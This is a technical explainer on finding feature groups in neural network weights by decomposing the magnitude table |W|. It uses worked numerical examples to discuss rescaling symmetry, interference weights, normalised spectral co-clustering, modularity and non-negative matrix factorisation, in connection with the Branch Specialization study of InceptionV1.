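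Most pairs in those networks have no connection, whereas a table of trained weights usually has some weight everywhere, which makes it harder for one unit to dominate a factor. In a 64-by-64 table with otherwise equal entries, one unit's weights would have to be about eight times as large as the rest before that unit accounted for half the squared length of the leading vector. Later factors are weaker, so they are easier to dominate. When Rohe and Zeng decomposed a table recording which words appear in 300,000 *New York Times* articles, they discarded 12 of the first 50 factors because a few articles dominated each one.

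### Why drop the signs?

Suppose that the two groups are completely separate, but one connection in each is inhibitory:

| | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| **B** | 0.9 | −0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| **C** | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| **D** | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | −0.9 |

A and B connect equally strongly to the same two units. But multiplying their rows entry by entry and adding the results gives 0.81 − 0.81 = 0, the same as for A and C, which share no partners. Every pair of rows gives 0, so SVD treats all four as equally unrelated. The four singular values are all 0.9 × √2 ≈ 1.27, so any four perpendicular vectors of length one can serve as the left singular vectors. One valid map puts A at (1, 0), B at (0, 1), and both C and D at the origin, which doesn't show the groups that are obvious in the table.

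With the signs removed, the singular values are 1.8, 1.8, 0 and 0. The first two are equal, so the map's two axes are still partly arbitrary. However, every valid choice of axes puts A and B at one point and C and D at another, exactly one unit away. The map now shows the groups, even though neither axis has a fixed meaning.

This example is the worst case for signed weights. If A excited both P and Q and B inhibited both, the signed table would still have a strong factor for the group, with A and B having opposite signs in it. Dropping the signs makes the result independent of how excitation and inhibition are arranged within a group.

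Taking absolute values removes the distinction between excitation and inhibition. In |W|, a unit that excites P and Q has the same row as one that inhibits them equally strongly, so the decomposition places both at the same point, even though their effects cancel when they are equally active. Units grouped this way act on the same partners but may have opposite effects on them. Unlike the factors of W, those of |W| also don't describe the signals that pass between the layers.

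### Overlapping groups

SVD requires its factors to be orthogonal, but groups of features may not be. This is why the factors in the first section's film ratings example were contrasts between genres instead of lists of each genre's members. In a network, the mismatch is most likely to cause problems when a unit belongs to two groups, as we would expect under superposition.

Suppose A and B connect only to P and Q, D and E connect only to R and S, C connects to all four, and every connection has strength 1. The first singular value is about 2.83, with scores of 0.71 for C and 0.35 for A, B, D and E. The second is 2, with scores of 0.5 for A and B, −0.5 for D and E, and zero for C.

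C belongs to both groups, but its score of zero on the second factor makes it seem to belong to neither. A unit with no connections would also score zero on that factor, but it would score zero on the first factor too, where C has the highest score. Dividing second scores by first scores, as Jin and colleagues do, puts C halfway between the groups. They use the same division to estimate mixed membership when there are more than two groups. K-means by itself would have to assign C to one group or make it a group of its own.

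### More than two groups

With three equal groups of two units in each layer, and connection strengths of 0.9 within groups and 0.1 between them, the singular values are 2.2, 1.6 and 1.6, followed by zeros. The first factor again gives every unit the same score. The second and third factors are equally strong, so nothing determines which contrast between groups comes second. The second factor could contrast the first group with the second and give the third a score of zero, or it could contrast the first group with the other two together. In the latter case, a map of the first two factors would show only two groups, because the second and third groups would land on the same point.

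Capturing k well-separated groups generally takes k factors without centring. Centring reduces this to k − 1 when every group has the same size and strength. A map of only factors 0 and 1, like those in *Branch Specialization*, can therefore hide groups that a third factor would reveal.

Adding factors doesn't always add groups, however. *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (2007) advises against clustering with the eigenvectors of a raw table of connections, because the two with the largest eigenvalues may come from the same block. The same can happen with |W|. Suppose A connects to P and B to Q with strength 0.9, and A to Q and B to P with strength 0.1. C and D each connect to both R and S with strength 0.3, and there are no connections between the two groups. The first group has singular values of 1.0 and 0.8, while the second has only one nonzero value, 0.6, so the top two factors both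 come from the first group. A map of those two factors puts A and B far apart and C and D together at the origin. In the same way, an axis that seems to show frequency across a whole layer might mostly reflect a division within one strong group.

### Factors of nearly equal strength

Exact ties are rare in trained weights, but near-ties cause almost the same trouble, because a small change in the weights can turn the factors a long way. The Davis–Kahan theorem, which *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* sets out for symmetric tables, limits how far:

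sin θ ≤ ‖H‖/δ

Here θ is the angle between the old and new directions, ‖H‖ is the size of the change, and δ is the gap between the chosen eigenvalues and the rest. The theorem extends to SVD if one puts |W| and its transpose in opposite corners of a larger symmetric matrix.

The plane containing the first two factors is much more stable than the axes within it. In the table of two equal groups, the singular values are 2.0, 1.6, 0 and 0. Adding a disturbance whose largest singular value is 0.1 can move each of them by at most 0.1. The first therefore stays at least 0.3 from the original values of the others, and the bound allows the first factor to turn by about 19 degrees. The first two stay at least 1.5 from the original values of the other two, so the plane tilts by less than 4 degrees.

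*Performance Analysis of Spectral Clustering on Compressed, Incomplete and Inaccurate Measurements* (2010) finds the same in simulations. With three underlying clusters, small changes to the table can greatly alter individual eigenvectors while the points remain easy to cluster. The angle between the subspaces the eigenvectors span before and after the change predicts how well clustering works, but the change in a single eigenvector doesn't, so it is safer to look for clusters on the map than to interpret its individual axes.

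Varimax, a method from psychology, can find better axes after the decomposition. It rotates the factors so that each has a few large scores and many near zero, without changing the approximation to the table. In the example of two equal groups, it turns the points (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5) into (0.71, 0) and (0, 0.71), up to order and sign, so only the members of one group have nonzero scores on each axis.

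Rohe and Zeng prove that Varimax can recover the underlying factors if they are independent and their scores have heavier tails than a bell curve. This answers the long-standing objection that if every rotation fits equally well, none can be the right one. A factor meets the tail condition whenever more than five-sixths of its scores, though not all, are exactly zero. A small group such as the curve detectors might be that sparse, but a division of the whole first layer into colour and black-and-white wouldn't be. *Optimal vintage factor analysis with deflation varimax* (2023) proves guarantees for a variant of Varimax under a condition similar to Rohe and Zeng's.

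We don't have the singular values from *Branch Specialization*, so we don't know how far apart they are for its "color?" and "frequency?" factors. If they were nearly equal, the two axes would be an arbitrary mixture. But the factors received the same names in both networks, and arbitrary rotations would be unlikely to line up with colour in both.

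## What must be true of the weights for their sizes to mean anything?

In every example so far, a weight of 0.9 counted as a stronger connection than a weight of 0.1. That can be wrong, because two networks can compute exactly the same function with very different weights, and a large weight can join unrelated features. The singular vectors of |W| are therefore meaningful only under several assumptions, some of which hold only after a correction.

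### The scale of a unit's weights

InceptionV1's units pass on only positive totals, a rule called *ReLU* (rectified linear unit). Multiplying the input by 10 multiplies the output by 10:

max(0, 10z) = 10 max(0, z)

So we can multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and its outgoing weights by 0.1, and every later unit receives the same input as before. *Path-conditioned training* (2026) defines this *rescaling symmetry* for any positive factor and any hidden unit. According to *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (2025), the symmetry also holds in networks with pooling and with skip connections, which carry signals past one or more layers.

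Take the earlier table of two equal groups, with 0.9 inside matching groups and 0.1 across, and rescale the later unit P in this way:

| | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **B** | 9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **C** | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| **D** | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Before the change, P and Q shared one point on the map of the later layer, and R and S shared another. Now the singular values are about 12.9 and 1.8. P is at (0.99, −0.03), Q is at (0.10, 0.00), and R and S are at (0.02, 0.71). Q is closer to R and S than to P, so k-means with two centres would group Q with them, although the network computes exactly what it did before.

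The columns of P and Q are still proportional, so P and Q lie in the same direction from the origin, and grouping the later units by direction would work here. It wouldn't prevent errors in grouping the earlier units. P's column now counts ten times as much as before when the earlier units' rows are compared, so two earlier units that differ only in their connection to P could end up far apart.

One repair is to put every unit on the same scale. Filan and colleagues did this when they trained networks with a penalty that favours clusterable weights, because rescaling could lower the penalty without making the network more modular. After each training step, they computed the length x of the vector of each unit's incoming weights and bias, multiplied that vector by √2/x, and multiplied the unit's outgoing weights by x/√2. In the example, this restores the original map if the biases are zero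 and the earlier units are already on the common scale.

The same repair works on a trained network if it is applied layer by layer from the input, because each step changes the incoming weights of the next layer. Its drawback is that a unit with very small incoming weights gets a column with the same norm as every other unit's, so the unit's weakness shows up only in the next layer's weight matrix.

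Networks with *batch normalisation* need a different correction first. Batch normalisation subtracts the average from each unit's total input, divides by its standard deviation, and applies a learned scale γ and a learned shift. Multiplying the incoming weights by 10 also multiplies the standard deviation by 10, so the network's output doesn't change even if the outgoing weights stay the same. The raw weights therefore have no meaningful scale. Filan and colleagues fold the normalisation into the weights by dividing them by the standard deviation and multiplying by γ.

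The TensorFlow version of InceptionV1 uses batch normalisation, but *Branch Specialization* doesn't mention folding it into the weights. If Voss and colleagues decomposed the raw weights, the second-layer units' distances from the origin are partly arbitrary. Even folding leaves an ordinary ReLU network, which one can still rescale unless the design fixes γ at 1.

Another repair uses the units' activity. If aᵢ and aⱼ are the typical sizes of the activity of earlier unit i and later unit j, then rescaling either unit leaves this quantity unchanged:

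|Wᵢⱼ| aᵢ / aⱼ

An earlier unit with typical activity 2 and weight 0.3 then counts for more than one with activity 0.2 and weight 1.5, because the first contributes 0.6 and the second 0.3. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) uses a related score, the variance of a unit's activity times the sum of its squared outgoing weights, to decide which units to remove from a network. It proves that rescaling doesn't change the ranking. But activity-based scores require running the network on data, so they depend on the choice of images as well as on the weights.

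Training with a penalty on the squares of all weights and biases discourages extreme rescaling, because the penalty is smallest when each unit's incoming weights and bias have the same sum of squares as its outgoing weights.

Other changes to the weights also don't change the function. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) points out that one can add a unit with arbitrary incoming weights and zero outgoing weights. This unit has no effect on the output, but its column in |W| can be arbitrarily large. One can also change the first layer's weights along any direction that never occurs in the input data.

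A similar ambiguity can arise between hidden layers. If two earlier units are always equally active, weights of 0.5 and 0.5 have the same effect as 5 and −4. None of the repairs above removes this ambiguity.

### One number for each grid of weights

Most pairs of convolutional layers require reducing each grid of weights to a single number, which the original experiment didn't need to do. This number can be the L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute values, or the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of squares. A three-by-three grid with one weight of 0.9 and eight zeros has an L1 norm of 0.9, and so does a grid of nine weights of 0.1, but their L2 norms are 0.9 and 0.3.

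Whether the L1 or L2 norm better measures a connection's effect depends on the earlier channel's activity. If neighbouring positions always have the same activity and all the weights have the same sign, the effect is proportional to the L1 norm. If the positions vary independently and by the same amount, the typical effect is proportional to the L2 norm. Real activity is somewhere between these extremes.

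Neither norm depends on how the weights are arranged, so shuffling the 25 numbers in a curve-shaped grid leaves both unchanged. Olah and colleagues describe units in InceptionV1 that detect a dog's head together with its neck and take input from head detectors only on the side where the head should be. The weights from the same input to the units for left-facing and right-facing dogs could have identical norms.

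This loss is sometimes useful for finding feature groups. In the circuit that Olah and colleagues studied, early curve detectors excite later ones of similar orientation and inhibit those of opposing orientation. Both kinds of connection have large norms, so reducing each connection to its norm keeps the curve family together but hides its division by orientation.

To keep the arrangement, one can give each position its own column. With 64 later channels and three-by-three windows, the table then has 576 columns, and two earlier channels are grouped together only if they connect to the same partners at the same positions. *Visualizing Weights* shows what position can add by factorising the weights of six high-low frequency detectors, which respond to fine texture on one side and coarse texture on the other. Two factors, one for each kind of texture, describe much of what all six detectors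 do, and the detectors differ in how they arrange these factors spatially.

Window width causes another problem in layers with branches. If individual weights are all around 0.02, a five-by-five grid has an L1 norm of 0.5 and an L2 norm of 0.1, while a one-by-one grid has 0.02 for both. A decomposition of the weights leading into one of InceptionV1's later blocks could then recover the window widths instead of any division between features. Scaling each later unit's incoming weights to the same total length corrects this exactly under the L2 norm, if the length excludes biases, because a unit's column in |W| then has the same length as its full list of incoming weights.

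### From units to feature groups

To measure how strongly the colour detectors in one layer connect to those in the next, we need to combine many weights into one number. Adding up the magnitudes favours large groups. If every weight is 0.1, the weights between two groups of 20 units add up to 40, while those between two groups of 5 add up to 2.5. The mean is 0.1 in both cases.

Taking the mean of each block removes the effect of group size, but SVD of the full table keeps it, because a block's singular value grows with its number of rows, a, and columns, b. To reproduce the full table's singular values, each entry of the pooled table should be the block's mean times √(ab). For the table of two equal groups, this gives entries of 1.8 inside matching groups and 0.2 across, and the singular values are 2.0 and 1.6, as before. The match is exact only when the weights within each block are equal.

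If the aim is instead to measure how much one group influences another, a further result from *Not all solutions are created equal* helps. One can duplicate a hidden unit and halve the outgoing weights of both copies without changing what the network computes. Suppose we do this to every unit in a group:

- For connections leaving the group, the sum of the magnitudes stays the same and the mean halves.
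- For connections entering the group, the sum doubles and the mean stays the same.

A measure that stays valid under both changes sums the weight magnitudes over the earlier group and averages over the later one. This gives the total weight that an average unit in the later group receives from the earlier group.

Whichever measure we use, we have to remove the weights' signs before averaging. Weights of +0.8 and −0.8 average to 0, while their magnitudes average 0.8. Some connections between InceptionV1's early and later curve detectors excite and others inhibit, so averaging the signed weights could make the detectors look almost unconnected.

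The drawback of removing the signs is that small random weights no longer cancel either. A hundred weights of size 0.05 with random signs average close to zero, but their magnitudes average exactly 0.05. A pooled magnitude is therefore informative only when we have something to compare it with.

### Units that represent several features

Under superposition, grouping units doesn't cleanly group features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) defines superposition more exactly: the features' directions (combinations of units) overlap, but a single decoder can still recover each feature to within some tolerance. Olah and colleagues point out that if two units have five meanings each, the weight between them stands for 25 connections between meanings, which we can't consider separately.

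This problem affects even the early layers. In 2024, Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on the first five layers of InceptionV1, including the second convolutional layer. An autoencoder of this kind approximates the layer's activity x as

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x)dᵢ

where fᵢ(x) is the activity of feature i, dᵢ is its direction, and b is a constant. The second layer's autoencoder had four times as many features as the layer has units. It split unit 44, which earlier researchers had been unable to classify, into features for brightness gradients, colour contrast and edges. A unit like this belongs with both the colour and the black-and-white units, so no single position on the map describes it well.

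Three layers later, in mixed3b, one unit responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it into two features for single curves and one for double curves. When Gorton strengthened the penalty that keeps most features inactive, the double-curve feature weakened and the other two grew. The double-curve feature may therefore be partly an artefact of the autoencoder. Other features filled gaps in the orientations that the curve-detecting units cover. These are selected examples, and Gorton doesn't estimate how common such mixing is.

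With features in place of units, we have to recompute the weights. If n₁ gives each earlier unit's share in one feature and n₂ gives each later unit's share in another, Olah and colleagues define the weight between the two features as

n₁Wn₂ᵀ = Σᵢⱼ n₁(i)Wᵢⱼn₂(j)

One could compute the weight between every pair of features, take absolute values and decompose the resulting matrix. The signs need to stay until each sum is complete, because terms with opposite signs can cancel. If feature n₁ is (0.7, −0.7) across two units, and both units have a weight of 0.8 to the same later unit, the feature's weight to that unit is 0.56 − 0.56 = 0. Taking absolute values before summing would give 1.12.

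### Interference weights

Even with the right features, some of these weights have no function. Suppose a layer has two units but represents three features, with directions 120 degrees apart, and the next layer represents the same features in the same way. The network only needs to pass each feature to its counterpart, so W is the identity matrix. The weight from each feature to its counterpart is 1, but the weight to each of the other two is cos 120° = −0.5.

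The weights of −0.5 exist only because three directions can't all be at right angles in two dimensions. A ReLU applied to each feature could discard the negative input, but in a table of magnitudes these weights look half as strong as the real connections. A table of only the real connections has three singular values of 1, one for each separate pair of features. The table of magnitudes has singular values of 2, 0.5 and 0.5, and its leading factor has equal entries for all three features.

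Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, studied *interference weights* in small networks whose intended connections they knew. In one experiment, the intended connections formed eight separate blocks, but the network had to pass 128 features through 16 dimensions. The real and interference weights overlapped in size, so dropping the small ones wouldn't have separated them.

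Another of their experiments is more worrying for a method based on magnitudes. It had two sets of 100 features, and features from different sets were never active together. The weights between the sets varied more than those within them, and some were very large and negative. This makes sense, because features that never occur together can share dimensions with little interference. But it means two groups could have large weights between them because they work separately.

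Comparing networks may help filter out interference. When Olah, Turner and Conerly trained two copies of a simpler toy model from different random starting points, the real weights were large in both copies, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. They describe all these results as very preliminary.

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found a clear case of a large but harmful weight in a model trained on real text to complete words from fragments. The model's largest weight from the fragment "IN" to a possible next fragment favours "utions". Since "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, this weight makes the prediction worse whenever it affects the output.

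Across the model, helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size. Turner and colleagues also estimated how much each weight changes the model's output. Removing the 70% with the least effect raised the prediction error by only about 0.01 nats, and this worked far better than removing the smallest weights. (A nat is a unit of information, and the model's error at the end of training was about 3.3 nats.)

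A weight's size can still be informative, however. One feature that responds to Chinese text had its largest weights to fragments of Chinese characters, as one would hope. Removing interference also still leaves many weights, since in a random sample of the weights between features, 47.6% were helpful on average.

This result comes from a language model, and the proportions may differ in an early vision layer. But it is good evidence that replacing units with features isn't enough to make |W| trustworthy. Weighting each connection by its measured effect looks more promising, though it again requires running the network.

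### Networks trained to have few connections

Another approach is to train a network to have few nonzero weights. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained language models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

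They then looked for the smallest part of each model that could perform simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to end a string. At the same overall prediction error, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models. The four main components of the quotation-mark circuit had only 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which the circuit used nine.

This makes it much easier to see which units connect to which, and it discourages the network from spreading one concept over many units. But Gao and colleagues found that only some of the units they checked had a single meaning across the training data. Turner and colleagues also report a replication by Drori in which small, readable circuits could be unfaithful to the model's computation.

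Sparse tables may not suit SVD especially well, because a single well-connected unit can more easily dominate a factor when most connections are absent. Gao and colleagues measured the size of circuits for chosen tasks, which doesn't show that the whole network divides into groups.

Sparse training also reduces capability and is very inefficient, and it is still hard to keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Most importantly for the claim in *Branch Specialization*, finding modules in a sparse network wouldn't show that ordinary networks have them. Gao and colleagues have begun to train sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with learned "bridges" that translate between their activity. This could eventually connect findings in sparse networks to ordinary ones, but the results are preliminary.

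### Layers that aren't adjacent

Decomposing the weights between neighbouring layers makes sense if a layer affects the rest of the network mainly through the next one. The first convolutional layer of InceptionV1 meets this condition because everything it computes passes through the second. Residual networks don't, because each block of layers adds its output to a running total, the *residual stream*, that every later block can read.

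Voss and colleagues point out that one can redraw a residual network with its blocks as parallel branches. In very deep residual networks, such as ResNet-152, they typically see the blocks specialise. They expect the residual stream to mix unusually many features and recommend studying the units inside the blocks instead.

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, also have a residual stream, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats as a channel through which layers communicate. A single matrix that reads from the stream is usually a poor choice for SVD of magnitudes, because the stream's axes can be arbitrary. In a transformer without normalisation layers, one can rotate the stream and adjust every matrix that writes to it or reads from it without changing the output. But a unit that reads from one coordinate of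 the stream, with weights (1, 0), would read from two after a rotation of 45 degrees, with weights (0.71, 0.71).

A better choice for two blocks is the product

W_out W_in

where W_out gives what each unit in the earlier block writes to the stream, and W_in gives how each unit in the later block reads from it. The product has a row for each earlier unit and a column for each later one, and rotating the stream doesn't change it. One can then remove the signs and decompose it.

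In this product, contributions of opposite sign really do cancel, because the stream adds them up. They don't always cancel when there is a ReLU between two matrices. *Visualizing Weights* gives the example of boundary detectors in InceptionV1, which respond to a change from fine to coarse texture in either direction. Fine texture can excite or inhibit them depending on the context, but multiplying the matrices makes the two effects cancel, as if fine texture didn't matter. The same caution applies to the narrow layers inside InceptionV1's branches, which researchers usually skip over by multiplying the matrices on either side.

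Products also create interference. The model that Turner and colleagues studied has a layer of 1,024 units and a stream of 256 channels. With a second layer of the same size, the product would contain more than a million weights but have at most 256 nonzero singular values. A network with 12 blocks also has 66 pairs of blocks to examine, and the groups may differ from pair to pair.

Transformers also have *attention heads*, which move information from one word to another. A path through a head adds more matrices to the product, but the amount of information the path carries depends on which words the head attends to in a particular text. Decomposing the weights alone therefore can't show how often the network uses such a path.

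## How does it differ from graph clustering and from decomposing signed weights?

Most of the evidence about groups in trained weights comes from graph clustering, not from SVD of |W|. For a single pair of layers, the two are almost the same calculation, so much of this evidence bears on the SVD method too. SVD of the signed weights measures something different, even though its formula looks closer to SVD of |W| than graph clustering does.

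### Two layers as a graph

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges. Two adjacent layers form a graph if each unit is a node and |Wᵢⱼ| is the strength of the edge between earlier unit i and later unit j. The graph is *bipartite* because every edge joins an earlier unit to a later one. Its *adjacency matrix* M has a row and a column for every unit in both layers, with |W| in the upper right block, |W|ᵀ in the lower left block, and zeros elsewhere.

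To find the eigenvectors of M, put uₖ and vₖ end to end in one long vector, (uₖ, vₖ). Then

M(uₖ, vₖ) = (|W|vₖ, |W|ᵀuₖ) = σₖ(uₖ, vₖ)

M(uₖ, −vₖ) = (−|W|vₖ, |W|ᵀuₖ) = −σₖ(uₖ, −vₖ)

So each factor of |W| gives the graph two eigenvectors, with eigenvalues σₖ and −σₖ. The *Handbook of Network Analysis* (2014) sets out this identity for bipartite graphs in general. If one layer has more units than the other, the remaining eigenvalues are zero. Mapping the units by their singular vectors therefore also maps the graph by its eigenvectors. But graph clustering usually starts from a different matrix because it has a different aim.

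### The normalized cut

The *cut* of a division is the total strength of the edges that cross between groups. Minimising the cut alone is no use, since putting every unit in one group gives a cut of zero. The *normalized cut*, or n-cut, corrects for this by comparing the cut with each group's *volume*, which is the sum of its units' total connection strengths:

n-cut = cut/vol(V₁) + cut/vol(V₂)

The table of two equal groups has weights of 0.9 inside matching groups and 0.1 across. The natural division puts A, B, P and Q on one side and C, D, R and S on the other. Eight connections of 0.1 cross it, so the cut is 0.8. Each unit has total strength 2, so each side has volume 8, and the n-cut is 0.8/8 + 0.8/8 = 0.2.

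*Randomized SVD Approximations for Spectral Co-Clustering of Word-Document Matrices* (2026) defines the n-cut for k groups as the sum, over all the groups, of the fraction of each group's connection strength that leaves the group. If all connections are equally strong and the groups are the same size, each fraction is (k − 1)/k, so the n-cut is k − 1. An n-cut of 1 therefore indicates no structure with two groups but a great deal with twelve, where the n-cut would be 11 if all connections were equally strong.

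Finding the division with the smallest n-cut is NP-complete, so researchers approximate it for large graphs. *Spectral clustering* is a family of methods that do this with eigenvectors. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) break a typical version into four steps: decomposing a matrix derived from the graph, selecting the leading eigenvectors, normalising the scores, and running k-means on them.

### From the n-cut back to SVD

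Dhillon (2001), in *Co-clustering documents and words using Bipartite Spectral Graph Partitioning*, worked out what this means for a bipartite graph. He wanted to group documents by their words and words by their documents at the same time, which is called *co-clustering*. Earlier and later units can take the place of words and documents:

1. For a given division, give every unit in V₁ the score √(vol(V₂)/vol(V₁)) and every unit in V₂ the score −√(vol(V₁)/vol(V₂)). If xᵢ and yⱼ are the scores of earlier and later units, and rᵢ and cⱼ are their total strengths (the row and column sums of |W|), then the n-cut equals Σᵢⱼ |Wᵢⱼ|(xᵢ − yⱼ)² divided by Σᵢ rᵢxᵢ² + Σⱼ cⱼyⱼ².
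2. These scores also balance, in the sense that Σᵢ rᵢxᵢ + Σⱼ cⱼyⱼ = 0. Keep this condition, but let the scores take any values instead of only two. This is the *relaxation*, and it turns a hard search into an eigenvalue problem.
3. The solution satisfies Σⱼ |Wᵢⱼ|yⱼ = (1 − λ)rᵢxᵢ, and the same with the layers exchanged, where λ is the smallest value that the ratio in step 1 can take.
4. Substitute uᵢ = √rᵢ xᵢ and vⱼ = √cⱼ yⱼ. The equations become those of an SVD, with singular value 1 − λ, of the table with entries

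|Wᵢⱼ| / √(rᵢcⱼ)

The only change to the SVD method is to divide each magnitude by the square roots of its row sum and column sum. The leading factor of this normalised table always has a singular value of 1 and is trivial, because each unit's score is proportional to the square root of its total strength, and dividing by that square root gives every unit the same score. The second factor contains the relaxed solution. Dhillon divides its scores by the same square roots and runs k-means on both layers together, which also matches the groups across layers. *Bipartite graph partitioning and data clustering* reaches an SVD by a similar derivation, and gives reviewers and films as another example of bipartite data.

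The relaxation also gives a lower bound on the n-cut. Step 2 allows all the two-valued scores, so no division into two groups can have an n-cut below 1 − σ₂, where σ₂ is the second singular value of the normalised table. For the two equal groups, σ₂ = 0.8, so the bound is 0.2, and the natural division has an n-cut of exactly 0.2.

The link to SVD depends on measuring a group by its volume. Dividing the cut by the number of units instead gives the *ratio cut*. But its relaxation uses the Laplacian matrix, for which the *Handbook of Network Analysis* notes that no corresponding SVD exists.

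### One unusually strong unit

Plain and normalised SVD differ most clearly when one unit is much stronger than the rest. In the earlier example of two equal groups, multiplying the incoming weights of the later unit P by ten gives row sums of 10.1, 10.1, 2.9 and 2.9, and column sums of 20, 2, 2 and 2.

| Later unit | Plain SVD, first two factors | Normalised SVD, second factor |
|---|---|---|
| **P** | (0.99, −0.03) | 0.08 |
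| **Q** | (0.10, 0.00) | 0.08 |
| **R and S** | (0.02, 0.71) | −0.46 |

The plain map puts Q nearer to R and S, as before. In the normalised version, P and Q have the same score, because a later unit's score depends only on what fraction of its strength comes from each earlier unit. The earlier units also separate correctly, with scores of 0.11 for A and B and −0.37 for C and D.

Normalising doesn't make the result fully independent of scale, however. The share of C and D's strength in connections to P and Q rises from 10% to 38%, and the n-cut of the same division rises from 0.20 to 0.33, although the network still computes the same function. Anyone comparing the n-cuts of different networks therefore needs to put the units on a common scale first.

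Very weak units cause the opposite problem. If we add an earlier unit and a later unit to the original table, with a connection of 0.01 between them and none to anything else, plain SVD gives this pair a singular value of 0.01, so the pair has almost no effect on the result. The normalised table gives it a singular value of 1, and splitting it off has an n-cut of zero, which is lower than the n-cut of the division we wanted.

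A common remedy is to add a constant τ to every unit's total strength before dividing. Li and colleagues list several methods that do this, including one that sets τ to the average total strength. Here that average is about 1.6, and using it as τ lowers the pair's singular value to about 0.006, compared with about 0.56 and 0.44 for the two main factors.

### What this means for the colour axis

Normalising would help show what the axis labelled "color?" in *Branch Specialization* measures. In the earlier table, the colour units only had larger weights and the units didn't form two groups, yet SVD separated the two kinds of unit with or without centring. After normalising that table, σ₂ is zero, so every division has an n-cut of at least 1, as it would if all connections were equal. In the other example, which had real groups with inside strengths of 0.9 and 0.5, the n-cut is only 0.14.

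The same calculation on the weights of InceptionV1 would limit how separate any two subgraphs could be. For example, if σ₂ were 0.3, no division of those two layers could have an n-cut below 0.7, which would largely contradict the idea that the weights between the subgraphs are relatively small. A large σ₂ would be more ambiguous, since it could come from a few weakly connected units.

Clusters found in a whole network are harder to interpret than clusters found in two layers, because they may be stages of processing instead of parallel streams. Suppose a network has six layers of units, and the five tables of weights between them have equal totals. Dividing the network between its third and fourth layers cuts one of the five tables, which gives an n-cut of 1/5 + 1/5 = 0.4. The network looks modular because this is well below the value of 1 for an evenly connected pair of layers, but the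 low n-cut reflects only the network's depth. With two layers, a division can't get a low n-cut this way, because separating the layers would cut every edge.

### Modularity maximisation

Another score for a division is *modularity*, Q, which Béna and Goodman used for their two-module network. It is the share of connection strength that falls inside groups, minus the share expected if each unit kept its total strength but connected at random. *Modularity maximisation* searches for the division with the highest Q. Unlike the n-cut, Q doesn't always improve when groups are merged, so the search can also determine the number of groups.

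For the two equal groups, 90% of the strength is inside the groups, compared with an expected 50%, so Q = 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. When two groups have equal volume, Q = (1 − n-cut)/2, so the two measures rank such divisions identically. Béna and Goodman's weakly specialised modules, with Q above 0.4, therefore had an n-cut below 0.2, which would look excellent for two groups.

Modularity is also closely related to centring. Instead of an average, it subtracts from each |Wᵢⱼ| the value expected from the two units' total strengths, rᵢ and cⱼ. This expected value is rᵢcⱼ/T, where T is the sum of the whole table. For the two equal groups, it is 0.5 everywhere, the same as the overall average. For the misleading colour table, it equals the original entries, so the subtraction leaves only zeros and there are no groups to find.

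*Unifying equivalences across unsupervised learning, network science, and imaging/network neuroscience* (Rubinov, 2025) shows that this correction is nearly the same as deleting the leading factor, as long as that factor roughly follows the nodes' total strengths. In maps of the brain's anatomical connections, the tables left by the two corrections had a correlation of 1.000. Across 24 biological, social, information and economic networks, the median correlation was 0.974, although the leading factor matched total strength less closely, with a median of 0.894.

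If Voss and colleagues didn't centre |W| in the original experiment, modularity maximisation would largely discard their colour axis, and the frequency axis would be the first one left. The colour axis might survive if they did centre it.

Rubinov also found that searching directly for good divisions gave better n-cuts on brain data than a standard spectral method. Eigenvectors give a fast approximation, so a better division may exist even when the spectral method finds a poor one.

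### Non-negative matrix factorisation

The factors of an SVD after the first mix positive and negative scores when the table has positive entries throughout. *Non-negative matrix factorisation*, or NMF, forbids this. It approximates |W| as

|W| ≈ Σₖ aₖbₖᵀ

where no score in any aₖ or bₖ is negative. Since nothing can cancel, each term has to be a part of the table that adds to the others.

NMF suits overlapping groups. In the earlier example, C connected to both groups, and SVD gave it a score of zero on the factor that separates them. NMF can reproduce the table exactly with two parts that share C, one containing A, B, C, P and Q, and the other containing C, D, E, R and S.

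However, the answer may not be unique, even when the fit is perfect. For the two equal groups, one solution gives A and B a score of 1 in the first part and 0 in the second, and does the reverse for C and D. P and Q then have scores of 0.9 and 0.1, and R and S have 0.1 and 0.9. Swapping the two layers' scores fits equally well, but then each later unit belongs to one part and each earlier unit belongs to both. One also has to choose the number of parts in advance, and choosing three instead of two can change all of them, whereas SVD keeps the first two factors and adds a third.

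*Visualizing Weights* uses a related method, one-sided NMF, which requires only one of the two sets of scores to be non-negative, so the weights can keep their signs. A unit in a later layer may take input from hundreds of channels, too many to plot. In its simplest use, the method reduces these channels to three factors, which the article shows as red, green and blue in a small grid for each unit. Grids for ten units in one of InceptionV1's 5×5 branches have clear spatial patterns, and grids from a much later layer have horizontal bands.

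The other use is to explain a chosen family of units. For the six high-low frequency detectors, the article breaks the high-frequency and low-frequency factors down into individual units of the third convolutional layer. The largest contribution to the high-frequency factor is 0.93, and the next four range from 0.73 to 0.55, so even this simple factor is spread over several units. People had already picked out this family by looking at its members, whereas |W| is used to find the families in the first place.

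*Visualizing Weights* lists three drawbacks of factoring weights:

- A factor can mix several meanings. For a boundary detector, one factor contains both high-to-low and low-to-high frequency detectors.
- Factors don't line up with the network's activation functions, which act on single units.
- Each unit gets its own set of factors, which makes it hard to assemble a picture of the whole network.

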